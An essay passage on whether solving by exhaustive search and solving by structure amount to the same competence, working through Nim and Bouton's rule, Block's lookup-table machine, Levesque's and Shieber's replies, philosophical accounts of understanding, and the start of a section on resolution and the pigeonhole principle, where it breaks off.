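# Solving by Exhaustive Search and Solving by Structure: Are They the Same Competence?

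## Two ways to solve the same problem

A solver facing a problem with finitely many possible answers can try them one by one until one passes a check, or it can use a regularity in the problem to avoid trying most of them. Both methods can reach the same correct answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one was used. Whether the two methods amount to the same competence is a question for philosophy, mathematics and computer science, where programs of both kinds play board games and prove theorems. The question also matters for the claim that an AI model "understands" a problem, because that claim often rests on the model's answers alone.

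The game of Nim shows the difference in an example small enough to check by hand. Two players face several heaps of objects and take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap. Whoever takes the last object wins. If the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 objects, the first player has twelve legal moves, and exactly one of them wins against good play.

### One position, solved twice

The first heap can hold 0 to 3 objects, the second 0 to 4 and the third 0 to 5, so the game has at most 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions. Ferguson's textbook *Game Theory* gives a procedure that labels all of them, working backwards from the end. The empty table is a loss for the player who has to move, because the opponent has just taken the last object. Any other position is a win if some move from it reaches a loss, and a loss if every move from it reaches a win. The procedure applies these two rules repeatedly until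 it finds no new losses. It labels two equal heaps a loss early on. The smallest loss with three non-empty heaps is 1, 2, 3, and the procedure finds 1, 4, 5 a little later. In total, it labels 18 of the 120 positions losses and 102 wins. Eleven of the twelve moves from 3, 4, 5 leave the opponent in a winning position. The twelfth reduces the heap of 3 to 1, which leaves the opponent with 1, 4, 5, a loss.

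The other way comes from a five-page paper by a Harvard mathematician, Charles Bouton's *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901). Write the heaps in binary, one under the other, and add each column without carrying, so that two ones make zero:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

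The sum is 010, and the winning move must change it to 000. Only the heap of 3 has a one in the middle column. Adding 010 to 011, again without carrying, gives 001, so the winning move reduces that heap to 1. This is the same move as before, but the solver has found it without looking at any other position.

The rule works because of two facts about even positions, meaning those in which every column holds an even number of ones. First, no move leads from one even position to another, because a move changes exactly one heap and makes the column of each changed digit odd. Second, a player can always move from any other position to an even one. The player finds the leftmost odd column, picks a heap that has a one there, and flips that heap's digits in all the odd columns. This move is legal because it makes the heap smaller. The leftmost flipped digit goes from one to zero, and the digits to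 its right can't add up to as much (1000 is larger than 0111). A player who has once left an even position can therefore do so at every later turn, while the opponent never can. Since the heaps only shrink, the game must end, and because the empty table is an even position, the player who keeps leaving even positions takes the last object.

Search and Bouton's rule agree wherever anyone can compare them in full. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) ran a backward search over all 512 positions of three heaps of up to seven objects, and it matched the rule on every one. But search takes far more computation on larger games. Ten heaps of up to 100 objects have 101^10 positions, about 1.1 × 10^20, and a machine that labelled a billion of them per second would need some 3,500 years. The rule needs ten additions, nine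 to combine the heaps and one to find the new size of the heap that has to shrink. Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games* that the rule's running time grows in proportion to the number of heaps and only with the logarithm of their sizes.

### The terms

*Exhaustive search*, or brute force, means trying candidate answers until one passes a check or none remain. *Structure* is a regularity in a problem that lets a short procedure replace the checking of many cases. In Nim, it is the evenness of the columns. Structure belongs to the problem whether or not a solver uses it, and the labelling procedure finds the even positions without using it. Once the labels exist, a program can store them in a *lookup table*, which pairs every possible input with its answer, and can then answer without searching.

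A *heuristic* is a rule that works in many cases but not all. An example is "Make the two largest heaps equal." It wins every two-heap game in which the heaps start unequal, because the player can then copy the opponent's moves on the other heap. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, following the rule means taking one object from the 5, which leaves 3, 4 and 4. The opponent can then remove the heap of 3, copy the player's moves and win.

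A *verifier* is a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. It doesn't need to contain the answers. For example, a verifier can check a complete labelling of Nim positions as wins or losses against three conditions: the empty table is a loss, every win has a move to a loss, and no loss has a move to a loss. A labelling that meets all three is correct, however it was produced.

*Competence* is a stable ability to get a class of cases right, as distinct from the score on one occasion. A player who picks moves at random from heaps of 3, 4 and 5 finds the winning move one time in twelve, but has no competence at Nim even then. Competence does not require a proof. Bouton recorded in a footnote that in October 1899 a Mr. Paul E. More described to him the version of the game in which whoever takes the last object loses, along with a method of play that was essentially the same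 as Bouton's. More "could give no proof of his rule". If he followed it, he would have played as well as Bouton, but he lacked a reason to trust it on heaps he had never tried.

### Between pure search and pure structure

Hardly any working solver relies only on search or only on structure. Search programs usually prune, which means they skip branches that cannot change the result. In Nim, a search can drop a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it, since a second refutation adds nothing. Alpha-beta search, the classical method of chess programs, applies the same logic to graded scores. A full search can also use a little structure, such as symmetry, to reduce the number of positions. Four heaps of up to four objects have 5^4 = 625 positions if the order of the heaps counts. Because the order makes no difference to the game, Oltean (2021), in *Evolving winning strategies for Nim-like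 games*, ignores it and works with only 70 positions.

Solving by structure can also draw on search. In *Puzzles reveal the limits of AI*, the computer scientist Cristopher Moore contrasts brute force with insight using the three-by-three magic square, in which the digits 1 to 9 must add up to 15 along every row, column and diagonal. There are 362,880 ways to fill the square, but Moore finds the solution by argument. Replacing each digit x with 10 − x produces another magic square. If only one solution exists apart from rotations and reflections, the central digit must stay the same, so x = 10 − x and the centre is 5. Parity then puts the even digits in the corners. This lovely derivation starts from the hint that the solution is essentially unique, and checking all 362,880 arrangements is one way to establish that.

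A structural argument can prove that a solution exists without finding it. In Chomp, two players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar whose bottom left square is poisoned; each bite removes a chosen square and everything above it and to its right. The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. Suppose she opens by taking only the top right corner. Either that wins, or the opponent has a winning reply. Every bite includes that corner, so she could have reached the position after that reply with her own first bite, and won. The argument doesn't show which opening wins, as Ferguson points out, and for a general rectangle somebody has to search for it.

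When a full search would take too long, a program can look some moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, gets this estimate from a neural network that learns from games the program plays against itself. The estimate steers the search towards promising moves, but it reflects whatever patterns the network has learned, including any that are wrong. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu tested such a program on Connect Four and Chomp, where exact solutions reveal every mistake. It played both games well but not perfectly. Zhou and Riis report that on Nim, learners of this type get much worse as the board grows.

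Search can also discover a rule. Oltean's program, without being given Bouton's rule, generated random formulas from the heap sizes and nine operations, including plus, minus, times and "xor", the programmer's name for addition without carrying. It scored each formula by counting how often the resulting labels broke the three conditions above, kept the better formulas and recombined them. With a population of 100 formulas, 41 of 50 runs reached a perfect score on the 70 positions within 100 generations. One of the winners was "a1 xor a2 xor a3, minus a4", which is zero exactly when Bouton's sum is zero. Bouton's proof shows that this formula also holds for heaps of a thousand, which a perfect score on 70 positions could not show by itself. Wu, Fang and colleagues, in *Automatic Synthesis of Generalized Winning Strategies of Impartial Combinatorial Games*, pursue the same aim with solvers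 that handle logical constraints. Their program proposes a formula, looks for a position that refutes it, and revises the formula. Both projects used search to find formulas that rely on the game's structure, so a solver that works by structure may itself have been found by search.

A table of solutions can also be compressed into something closer to a rule. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes a program that stores its solutions as finite automata, simple machines that read a position piece by piece and store only their current state, which is one of a limited number. For m heaps of n objects there are (n+1)^m positions, but the number of states in the automaton grows only in proportion to m times n. Ten heaps of a hundred objects need on the order of a thousand states, compared with 10^20 table entries. The same technique saved much less on chess, which suggests that the saving depends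 more on the game than on the method.

Garrido Merchán's study measures this range. A language model wrote small game-playing networks without training, setting every weight from the rules of the game. Where it knew no exact rule, it built in heuristics. For tic-tac-toe, these were to win if possible, otherwise block, otherwise make a double threat, and so on. It then compared the result with a full search and stored the right move for each position where the heuristics failed.

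| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three heaps of up to 7 | 512 | 0 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board | 104,399 | 751 (0.7%) |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 (1.8%) |
| Othello, 4 × 4 board | 45,387 | 2,537 (5.6%) |
| Dots and Boxes, 2 × 2 boxes | 4,095 | 556 (13.6%) |
| Wythoff's game, two heaps of up to 7 | 64 | 57 (89%) |
| Chess, king and rook against king | 175,168 | one per position |

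These counts are upper limits, since better heuristics might leave fewer exceptions. Wythoff's game, which is Nim with two heaps and the extra move of taking the same number from both, has a short exact rule, but the networks in the study still had to use a table. The losing pairs are nφ and nφ², each rounded down, where φ is the golden ratio and n is any whole number. Because φ is irrational and the networks had limited precision, no network of fixed size could compute the rule for every n. A person with a pocket calculator could use the rule without a table, so whether a problem offers usable structure depends partly on the operations available to the solver.

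### Method and reach

The method a system uses to solve a problem does not settle how far its competence extends. *Narrow competence* is strong ability on one class of cases that does not carry over to closely related ones, and Bouton's rule is a good example. With two heaps of one object each, the columns are even, so the rule counts the position as lost for the player to move. In Wythoff's game, that player can take both objects and win immediately. Even the version of Nim in which the player who takes the last object loses requires a modification, which Bouton supplied. The player follows the original rule until a move would leave only heaps of one, then leaves an odd number of them. The American Mathematical Society's *Solving Nim* notes that people have been tempted to expect the same modification to work for other games, and that it does not. The labelling procedure, the cruder of the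 two methods, takes the rules of a game as its input and handles Wythoff's game without change.

*Global coherence* is the property that a system's answers across a whole domain fit one consistent account of it. A complete table of Nim positions has it for Nim, because its labels meet the three conditions everywhere. Over a wider domain, say all games in which players take objects from heaps, the picture is different:

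| | Narrow | Globally coherent across heap games |
|---|---|---|
| **Search** | A stored table of all Nim positions up to some heap size | The labelling procedure, run afresh on the rules of each game |
| **Structure** | Bouton's rule | The Sprague–Grundy theory |

The Sprague–Grundy theory, from the 1930s, covers every finite game in which both players have the same moves and the last to move wins. It assigns each position a number, which is the size of the single Nim heap the position is equivalent to. When a position consists of several independent games, Bouton's addition combines their numbers. Finding the number for one of those games may still take a search.

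Neither method guarantees coherence. A player might use Bouton's rule when three heaps differ in size and the equal-heaps heuristic otherwise. This player would count both 3, 4, 4 and 4, 4 as losses for whoever must move, although one move leads from the first to the second. At least one of these judgements must be wrong, and an observer can see this without knowing the solution of Nim. Kong and colleagues found a comparable fault in guided search. Their Chomp player often won but did not reliably return the game to positions with Sprague–Grundy number zero, as any consistent winning strategy must do at each turn.

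Three questions remain about the two kinds of solver. The first is whether they differ in what they can do. Both can solve the 512 small positions, and only the solver that uses structure finishes on ten heaps of a hundred, but most problems of interest lie somewhere between these extremes. The second is whether an outsider can detect the difference. Answers alone will not reveal it as long as the table covers every position the outsider thinks to ask about, so the test has to change the problem, limit the search or inspect the machine's workings. The third is whether "understanding" is the right name for the difference. Moore would keep the word for the solver who sees why the centre must be 5. It is less clear what to call a player who knows the correct rule for Nim but has no idea why it works.

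## Philosophical arguments about answer lists and understanding

A player with a complete table of Nim positions makes the same winning moves as a player who uses Bouton's rule, but many people would hesitate to say that both understand the game. Philosophers have mostly argued about this hesitation using the example of conversation, because of a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing wanted the test to replace the question "Can machines think?" But the judge sees only the machine's answers, which might all come from a stored list.

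The computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that a machine with a stored response to every possible input would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking, although it "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". The computer scientist Stuart Shieber credits them with the first sketch of the argument in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). The philosopher Ned Block worked it out in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981).

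### Block's machine

Block argues against the view that intelligence is nothing more than a way of behaving. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. Before attacking the view, he fixes two problems with it. The first is that the result of an actual Turing test depends on the judge, and judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and returning stock questions about them, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without circularity. The second is that someone who is paralysed or playing dumb can be intelligent without replying sensibly, so he requires only the capacity to do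 so. The revised view is that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those nobody happens to make.

Block then argues as follows:

1. Suppose that this capacity is enough for intelligence. Then nothing can have the capacity and lack intelligence.
2. A typist can produce only finitely many different strings of sentences in an hour, because English has finitely many words. The strings that form a sensible conversation are therefore finite in number as well.
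3. A machine could store all of these strings and take its replies from them. It would then have a sensible reply to anything a judge could type within the hour.
4. Such a machine has no intelligence.
5. So the capacity is not enough. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

He calls this conclusion psychologism. The machine is a lookup table whose input is the whole conversation so far. A team of programmers fills it beforehand with strings of sentences, perhaps by writing down what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on until the hour is up. A list could in principle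 also control a robot, because senses with a finite grain, like the dots of a newspaper photograph, can receive only finitely many different inputs in a given time.

The argument depends on the fourth step. Block holds that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and he supports this with a story about chess. A man named Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with White against one and Black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Jones looks like a genius until we learn his method, which he found in a comic book. We then change our opinion of him, even though the moves he played are the same. Block's machine works in much the same way. If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun and put it in.

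This suggests that the competence belongs to whoever compiled the list. Block accepts the suggestion only in part. He says it does not apply to every machine that has a designer, because a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would give replies its designers never thought of. In a footnote, he also imagines that the list machine came about by cosmic accident, without programmers. It would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. The Nim table also weakens the suggestion, because a backward search can compile it without anyone knowing about even columns. A reliable source can therefore produce a correct list without grasping the structure. An accidental list might contain the same entries, but nobody would have a reason to trust them before checking.

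Block admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks. He speaks of a "richness" of processing and guesses that it has to do with applying abstract principles. He thinks a clear counterexample is enough for his purpose, just as we can tell that a definition of life that covers paper clips is wrong even if nobody has a better one. He also doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do. His psychologism rules out at least one kind of process and leaves all others open. If friendly Martians traded with us and wrote for our journals, and psychologists then found that their minds worked by quite different mechanisms, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

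Hanoch Ben-Yami objects to the last step of the argument. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Block had considered one way the behaviour might reveal this, which is that a list from last year contains no sensible comment on this morning's news. Block replied that ignorance is not stupidity, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That reply saves the thought experiment but limits what the machine can talk about.

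John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, has a different target from Block's machine, though people often mention the two together. Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese, which he doesn't know. He follows the instructions and hands back characters that native speakers find natural, and he concludes that correct behaviour can occur without understanding. The usual reply is that the man and the book together understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the book and still not understand a word. The book could contain any program, so if the argument works, it counts as much against a program that uses Bouton's rule as against a table, and can't be used to tell them apart. Block's argument applies only to a trivial kind of program, and he believes that some systems that merely manipulate symbols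 are intelligent.

### What the size of the list shows

Block roughly estimated how long his list would be. He supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not think this mattered, because a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition of intelligence, whether or not anyone could build it. This is correct as an answer to a definition, but it leaves open how much we can learn from the behaviour of machines that do exist.

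The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), takes up that question with a simpler room. The man in it cannot add, but people pass him sheets of twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back each sum. Levesque first gives him Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on, then copies out the answer he reaches. He is plainly not adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so every atom would have to hold 10^100 sums. A shorter book that covered only 10^20 of the possible inputs would have a one in 10^180 chance of including a random sheet.

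Book B is a pamphlet containing a table of the sums of all pairs of single digits, and instructions for using the table on one column at a time, starting from the right and carrying what is left over. Adding a digit to the running total takes three lookups, so to add twenty ten-digit numbers the man needs 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises the pamphlet has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know that the marks are numbers. Such a person is like Mr. More, who could play Nim correctly but had no proof.

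Between these two books there are others:

| Book | Stored sums | Method |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^200 | Find the complete list of twenty numbers |
| C | 10^20 | Add one whole number at a time to a running total |
| D | 10,000 | Add by columns that are two digits wide |
| B | 100 | Add by columns that are one digit wide |

Levesque counts using any of the books except Book A as addition, because Book D treats pairs of digits as single digits in base 100, and Book C does the same with ten-digit numbers in base 10^10. He says we look for a general competence, so the size of the table isn't what separates these books from Book A. A man who uses Book C's enormous table as one part of a procedure that works for lists of any length is adding. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, and he looked up the answer in the same table, he would not be adding. Book B needs perhaps one more page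 to handle numbers of any size, while Book A covers only the cases it lists.

Levesque concludes that any book that could exist and does the job would teach its reader to add. No list could cover every set of twenty numbers, even though each set fits on half a page, so he finds it absurd to suppose that a list could sustain an unlimited conversation in Chinese. He infers that a reader who can't look the answer up must take the numbers apart and combine the pieces, but he doesn't prove that no other way exists. A very short book could instead contain instructions to take one away from any number on the sheet that is not yet zero, add one to a tally, and repeat until only zeros remain. The tally then passes through every number below the answer, much as a search passes through its candidates. This method is correct for all inputs, but with twenty large numbers it needs up to 2 × 10^11 steps,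 which would take more than 6,000 years at one step per second. A limit on memory therefore excludes lists, but excluding brute force also requires a limit on time.

Daniel Dennett had pressed Block on a similar point at a conference in 1978. He proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an "exponential explosion of search", in which each further step multiplies the work. Block answered that accepting this condition already concedes his main claim, because the condition concerns what goes on inside the system. He added that if the system only has to postpone the explosion until the conversation is over, some version of his machine might meet the condition. If the system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail the condition, since nobody has shown that human thinking does more than postpone it.

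Shieber accepts that Block has refuted the definition, but argues that a test of behaviour can reveal the property Block says is hidden. He replaces Dennett's condition with one about storage, because the memory Block's machine needs grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. He requires an intelligent system to have a general capacity for sensible replies and storage that does not grow in this way. To show that a judge could establish both from outside, he borrows the interactive proof from computer science, in which a verifier questions a prover until the chance of error is negligible.

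His example concerns two large networks of points and lines. The prover claims that they are different networks, not the same one drawn twice. The verifier secretly picks one, scrambles it, and asks the prover which one it was. A capable prover can always tell if the networks differ, but he can only guess if they are the same, and he would guess correctly ten times in a row less than once in a thousand attempts. The verifier is convinced without comparing the networks herself or knowing how the prover tells them apart.

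A judge in a Turing test can similarly infer a system's general capacity from a sample of its conversations. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 of 100 darts land in the red, the red area probably covers more than half of the board. He counts a system as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and he passes it if it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of k conversations drawn at random. The chance that a system without the capacity passes is then below e^(−k/16), which is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for a thousand.

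The remaining question is how long conversations must be before no list can cover enough of them. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, starts from a physical estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits, and raises it to 10^200 to be safe. English text carries about one bit per character, so each additional character doubles the number of texts a list would have to allow for. That number reaches 10^200 after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at a normal speaking rate. Shieber (2014), in *Calculating the critical Turing Test length*, a supplement to later work, makes the limit depend on the radius of the machine's storage and on how densely it packs information.

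Shieber points out two properties of interactive proofs that also limit what a test can show. First, the proof convinces only the verifier who chose the questions. Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can't rule out that the two sides agreed on the questions beforehand, a problem that researchers on language programs call the "cooked demo". Second, a man in the middle can pass the test by relaying each question to someone competent, which is Jones's trick with the two grandmasters. To rule this out, a judge has to know that the system is cut off from outside help, and no transcript can show that.

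Block's conceptual point still holds. Two systems could in principle give the same answers to every question even if one of them were a list, so giving the answers is not the same as being intelligent. But a list is not a serious explanation of success when the tester draws questions at random from far more possibilities than any memory can hold. Success is then evidence that the system has found some shorter way to produce the answers, which could be structure, a search that happens to be fast enough, or a patchwork of heuristics. Block suggested that a modest list combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who "would soon get bored" in a long test and stop paying attention.

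The argument doesn't apply to small domains. Ten heaps of a hundred objects have about 10^20 Nim positions, which is roughly what Levesque considered the limit of storage in 2009, but the answers to a published set of a few thousand test questions are easy to store. The philosopher David Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), recalls an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2017), in which neural networks with millions of parameters learned to reproduce randomly assigned labels without error. Random labels have no regularity to find, so the networks must have memorised them. When the same networks learned from real labels, they also performed well on new cases. A network that could have memorised its examples may still have found a pattern in them, and its score on those examples doesn't show which it did.

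### What understanding might consist in

A system may have a shorter way to its answers and still not understand the subject. Philosophers disagree about what else understanding requires. In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare the competing accounts using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite set of measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. EQUATION computes the distance as half of g times the square of the time, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It ignores air resistance and gets 76% right. A scientist they call Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, because the score is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode prefers EQUATION and treats the score as indirect evidence of understanding. The two agree on all the facts about the programs and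 disagree only about what understanding is.

EQUATION's lower score is relevant to an older dispute about whether understanding has to be accurate. Some philosophers point out that science teaches with fictions, such as frictionless planes and perfectly rational agents, that help people understand real planes and agents. Their opponents reply that these fictions help only because of what is true in them. Both sides can regard EQUATION's errors as harmless, since it correctly gives how distance depends on time when air resistance is negligible. Its errors come from leaving out air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's errors have no common source.

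Dr Decode's preference fits accounts on which understanding is a grasp of dependence, or how one thing in a domain varies with another. These accounts start from the everyday idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. EQUATION represents a dependence that holds for all times, since doubling the time always multiplies the distance by four. LOOK-UP holds numbers that conform to this relation but does not represent it. In Nim, the stored table also fails this standard, while Bouton's rule meets it by relating losing to the columns of the heap sizes. A searcher meets it in part, since it represents how each move changes the position but not how winning depends on the heaps. Chen and colleagues recommend that any claim about understanding name both the system and what it is supposed to understand. The searcher needs this distinction because, on this account, it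 understands the moves of Nim but not which positions are lost.

A representation can also go unused. If neuroscientists found Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the brain of a student who regularly misapplies it, few teachers would say that the student understands gravity. This is a reason to look for understanding in what someone can do. Wittgenstein's followers hold, for example, that to understand the word "bottle" is to be able to use it properly. Of the abilities that philosophers have proposed, James Woodward's is the most relevant to solvers. It is the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

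What-if questions about Nim can change either the heaps or the rules. If the heaps held 3, 4 and 6 instead of 3, 4 and 5, Bouton's rule would immediately give the new winning move, reducing the 3 to 2. The rule works for heaps of any size, whereas a searcher needs enough time and a table must include the position. If the rules changed to those of Wythoff's game, the searcher would only have to run again, while someone who knew only Bouton's rule would go on applying it and lose. On an account based on what-if questions, the rule-follower therefore gets more credit than the searcher when the heaps change, and less when the rules change.

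Someone who also knows the proof does better with the second kind. The proof depends on there being no move from one even position to another, but in Wythoff's game a player can move from two heaps of one to the empty table, and both positions are even. A person who remembers the proof can see that it fails here and that the rule is no longer reliable, even before finding a better one. Some accounts make this sort of ability central to understanding, which they identify with knowing explanations or being able to judge between competing ones. By that standard, the table, the searcher, the bare rule and Mr. More all fall short, but Bouton does not, because he understood why his method worked. Whether a correct proof always explains is a separate question, which belongs with the mathematical cases.

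Accounts that define understanding purely by abilities have trouble with Block's machine. Chen and colleagues note that, on an ability account, EQUATION can rank above LOOK-UP because it can predict the distance for a time that LOOK-UP doesn't contain. But Block's list has no such gaps. Within its hour, the machine answers every what-if question sensibly and offers explanations, as Aunt Bertha would. Someone who thinks understanding consists in these abilities has to either accept that the machine understands or add a condition on how it works. The problem disappears for machines of realistic size, but only because they can't hold such a list.

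One such condition is compression. Chen and colleagues cite Wilkenfeld's "Understanding as compression" as an account that combines an internal representation with the ability to use it. Bouton's rule compresses the answers well, while a stored list compresses them poorly because it simply repeats them. But the searcher's program is short too. It consists of the rules of Nim and the instruction to work backwards from the empty table, which together fix the label of every position for heaps of any size. By length alone, the searcher therefore compresses Nim about as well as Bouton did, but only Bouton's rule can produce an answer for many large heaps in a reasonable time. A compression account must therefore also require that whoever has the short description can use it, and how much time that should allow is partly a matter of convention. Mathematicians have formal measures for both description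 length and computation time.

Freeborn builds his account on Dennett's idea of a real pattern. A pattern in data is real if a finite procedure describes the data more briefly than a complete list would and predicts them clearly better than chance. A system has what Freeborn calls systematic understanding if it contains an internal model that captures such patterns, stable rules connect the model's states with those of its subject, and the system derives reliable predictions from the model. A system that has only memorised its data has no systematic understanding. A searcher seems to qualify to some extent, because it derives its predictions from the rules of Nim, which are a real pattern. A system that uses the even columns has captured a further pattern, which the searcher's program doesn't include.

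Neural networks are hard to classify as either a list or a rule. Freeborn explains that the most common kind computes a function made of flat pieces joined at their edges, so the network is literally a device for fitting curves. Suppose such a network learns from objects that fall for up to ten seconds without air resistance. With g rounded to 10, an object falls 500 metres in that time, and the network can follow the curve closely with a chain of short straight lines. Unlike LOOK-UP, it will predict the distance after 4.37 seconds very well without having been given that example. But beyond ten seconds the last straight line may continue. The network would then predict about 1,500 metres after twenty seconds, while the equation gives 2,000. It has captured a real pattern within a range, but has no representation of the square that produces it.

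### Consciousness, degrees and kinds

All of these accounts could apply to a system that experiences nothing. Some philosophers think that some or all understanding requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The person seems to understand the fact better afterwards, or in another way, and perhaps only a being with conscious imagination can understand it in that way. Moore's solver of the magic square might make a similar claim about the moment she sees that the centre must be 5.

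Others object that the feeling of having understood is a poor guide to whether someone has. Researchers also have no accepted way to measure experience in a machine. Experience might also help to produce understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form a correct idea of love without having felt it, but the understanding would still lie in the idea. Requiring conscious insight does little to help compare the solvers, because storing answers, searching for them and applying Bouton's rule do not differ in a way that would make one program conscious and the others not. If understanding does require conscious insight, a machine might pass every other test in this area and still lack understanding, and the difference between search and structure would be a difference in something else, such as competence.

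Understanding might also require an ability to have the right kind of origin. If the entries in LOOK-UP come from real measurements, the program has a connection to falling objects that a formula without any history might lack. Chen and colleagues think this could justify saying that LOOK-UP understands something narrow, such as how these objects fall under these conditions. Saying that it understands gravity would be too generous.

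Such disagreements are less troubling if understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn describes a range from pure memorisation to a compact model that predicts well under many conditions, with most real systems in between. He suspects that neural networks typically have a "fractured understanding", relying on many fragments that each work in their own area and rarely on a few principles reused everywhere. The variables they learn often don't correspond to the natural variables of the subject. If he is right, a network can solve a hard problem and fail at a closely related easier one without either result being misleading. In the terms of this report, its competence would be real but narrow in places, and its answers would lack global coherence.

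There may also be kinds of understanding that can't be ranked on a single scale. The searcher is better than the rule-follower when the rules change and worse when the heaps grow, so it makes little sense to ask which of them understands Nim more. Chen and colleagues favour a framework that allows for several senses of the word. Almost any claim about a machine could then be true in some sense, and they try to prevent this by asking whoever makes the claim to say which sense is meant and whether the evidence fits it. Whoever makes the claim also needs to describe the system. A language model on its own, the same model with a search program, and the model together with a person who guides it are three different systems, and any of them may understand something that the others don't. Much of the dispute over the Chinese room is about which system Searle was describing.

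### What the accounts predict

Although the accounts disagree about what understanding is, they lead to similar expectations about what one can observe. A solver that has found the structure of a problem should carry its success over to new cases (transfer), say what would change if the problem were different (counterfactual answers), give reasons that apply beyond the case at hand (explanation), and do all this with modest time and memory (economy). Nim shows how the four can come apart:

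| Solver | Transfer to larger heaps | Counterfactual: Wythoff's extra move | Explanation: why is 1, 4, 5 lost? | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table | Fails where the table ends | Keeps giving the old answers | None | One lookup, vast memory |
| Search | Succeeds until time runs out | Succeeds after a new run | A refutation of each of the ten moves | Work grows with the number of positions |
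| Bouton's rule | Succeeds | Keeps giving the old answers | Every column is even | A few additions |
| Rule and proof | Succeeds | Recognises that the rule may fail | Why even columns lose | A few additions |

Only the explanations separate all four solvers, but they are not reliable enough to use alone. A test on larger heaps cannot distinguish the bare rule from the rule with its proof, and when the game's rules change, the bare rule does as badly as the table. To find out how a system solves a problem, a tester therefore has to give it several of these tests and look at the pattern of successes and failures.

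Each of them can also mislead. Transfer counts for little if the "new" cases were in the system's training data, or if its designers had prepared it for the test. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A failure isn't conclusive either, because a system may have an ability that the test didn't bring out. Explanations are the easiest to fake for a system trained on a lot of text, because it can memorise Bouton's proof. A tester can improve on this by asking the system to use the explanation, for instance to say which step of the proof fails in Wythoff's game and to name a position where it fails. Economy can't be observed in the answers, so the tester has to limit the system's time and memory or record how much of each it uses. But it is the only one of the four tests that Block's machine could not pass, because the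 machine can answer everything but needs more memory than the universe contains.

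## What mathematics proves about search and structure

How much work a solver can save by using structure is partly a mathematical question, and for a few problems mathematicians have proved the answer. The best-known case is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 11 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 10 holes. Checking every case means going through 10^11 ways of sending 11 pigeons to 10 holes, while counting takes one line, because 11 is more than 10. A clever search might skip nearly all of the cases, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that search is slow here. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that resolution, a widely used kind of reasoning, cannot skip enough of them to be fast.

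### Resolution and the pigeons

Resolution is the rule of inference behind the standard satisfiability solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a list of yes/no conditions true all at once. Each condition, called a clause, joins simple statements with "or". Take three pigeons A, B and C and two holes, and write A1 for "A is in hole 1". Three clauses give each pigeon a hole, such as "A1 or A2". Six more keep the pigeons apart, such as "not A1 or not B1". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution joins the two clauses and drops that statement. Ten such steps lead to a contradiction, which proves that the three pigeons don't fit:

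| Step | Clauses combined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 or A2; not A1 or not B1 | A2 or not B1 |
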